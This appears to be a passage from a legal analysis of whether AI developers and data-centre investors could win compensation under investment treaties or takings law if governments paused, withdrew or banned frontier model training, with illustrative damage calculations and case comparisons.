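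Technology investors are already using treaties against other governments. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked an emergency supply law against Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Wingtech gave notice of a dispute under the treaty between China and the Netherlands, according to White & Case. American investors in the retailer Coupang have threatened South Korea with a claim over its response to a data breach.

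An order withdrawing one model would hardly affect the owner of a data centre, and a ban on training would give the owner a good claim to compensation only if it had built the site solely for training.

Moratoria on building data centres are a more immediate threat to these owners. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 American projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, according to a count cited by Quinn Emanuel. At least eleven state legislatures have considered moratorium bills. A town's moratorium can make the United States liable under a treaty, because international law treats the acts of local authorities as acts of the country.

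Most of these owners would still have weak claims, because opponents usually stop a project before it has all its permits and a pause that applies to every new data centre looks like ordinary regulation. A foreign owner that already had a signed grid connection and a tax agreement would have a stronger claim, closer to that of Windstream, the wind developer that held an electricity contract when Ontario imposed its moratorium. Quinn Emanuel compares a targeted revocation with the one in *Bear Creek*.

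| Order | US developer against the United States | US developer against the UK or an EU state | Foreign shareholder or data-centre owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Very weak takings claim; better to seek an injunction | Weak claim in national courts | Weak, unless the pause is arbitrary or keeps being extended |
| Withdrawal of a model | Weak takings claim; good case for cancellation if evidence is thin | Reasonable chance of cancellation, less of damages | Shareholder may allege unfair treatment; data-centre owner loses little |
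| Permanent ban | Weak for a diversified company, arguable for a start-up | Weak if the state gave notice and reasons; treaty claim possible in nine EU states | Arguable for a site built only for training, if no security exception applies |

### How the legal tests reduce the sums

Suppose an investor overcomes these obstacles and wins on liability. The table starts with the developer's full claim, and each later row applies a further reduction to the row above.

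| Stage (illustrative, $ billion) | Six-month pause | Withdrawal | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full claim | 12.8 | 4.0 | 200 |
| No profits from untrained models | 1.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Losses the developer could avoid | 1.35 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Security accounts for 60% of the halt | 0.54 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Complete defence or no jurisdiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reduction is by far the largest, because a tribunal may refuse to forecast profits without an earnings record. The withdrawn model has an earnings record, so the claim for it is not reduced.

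The next row assumes that the developer could sublet half of its idle capacity at half price, which cuts the wasted rent by a quarter. For the withdrawn model, it assumes that the developer keeps 70 per cent of the income because customers move to its older products. The 60 per cent reduction for security comes from *Devas v. India*.

A tribunal might still accept the forecast, as the one in *Tethyan* did for an unbuilt mine. The $200 billion would then depend heavily on the discount rate. If it represents $24 billion a year in perpetuity, raising the rate from 12 to 20 per cent reduces it to $120 billion. If the developer also had only a 50 per cent chance of getting safety approval for its future models, the sum falls to $60 billion. That is still more than the roughly $50 billion that arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the former owners of the oil company Yukos in 2014, so a tribunal would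 want very strong evidence before awarding it.

The discount rate matters much less for the pause. At 20 per cent, the delay would cost about $10.5 billion instead of $11 billion, because a higher rate reduces the present value of the future profits but increases the share of that value lost by waiting.

A shareholder can claim only its own loss. For an investor with 5 per cent of the developer, the $200 billion claim becomes $10 billion, and the $3.24 billion near the bottom of the table becomes about $160 million. A government should still add up the claims of every protected investor, since an industry-wide halt would affect many companies.

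### Whether an agreement between states would change liability

If the United States, the UK and the EU states agreed to stop training above the same threshold, each government could better answer the charge that its halt was arbitrary or protected local companies. It could also show that the halt would work. A developer could object to a pause in only one country, as Uniper did to the coal ban, by arguing that the activity would move abroad. That objection would be much weaker if the countries where the training would otherwise move had stopped too.

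The agreement could also reduce the loss. A developer that pauses alone may never regain its lead, but if its rivals stop on the same day, it may lose only time. But the developers would all try to sublet their idle chips at once, which could make it harder to find tenants. If the unusable share of the invented developer's capacity rose from 60 to 80 per cent, its wasted rent during the pause would rise from $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion.

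The states could also limit claims directly by agreeing that investors from one participating country may not bring arbitration against another participating country's government over the halt, as EU states did for energy disputes in February 2026. This would work best if the states amended their investment treaties before the halt began, when no investor had yet filed a claim.

The main argument against any change in liability is that a government cannot cancel its promises to one party by making new promises to another. *Micula v. Romania* supports this. Romania had offered tax and customs incentives to investors in poor regions, then withdrew most of them early because it wanted to join the EU. The tribunal accepted this aim as reasonable but held, by majority, that Romania had treated the investors unfairly. A Singaporean investor could make the same argument if Singapore had not signed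 the AI agreement, although the security exception in Singapore's treaty might still defeat the claim.

National constitutions would still apply. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the US Supreme Court let the president suspend American companies' lawsuits against Iran under the agreement that freed the hostages in Tehran. The Court did not decide whether the suspension was a taking, but said Dames & Moore could raise that question in the Court of Claims. An AI agreement could give the US government a stronger reason for a halt without settling who should pay for it.

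The critics are right about constitutional claims and about investors whose home countries stay outside the agreement. For other claims, an agreement could lower liability considerably, but only if it expressly addresses compensation. If governments only promise each other to stop training, they would have better evidence for their defence, but every existing investment treaty would remain in force. A binding order from the UN Security Council would go further, because UN members' obligations under the Charter take priority over their other treaties. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order.
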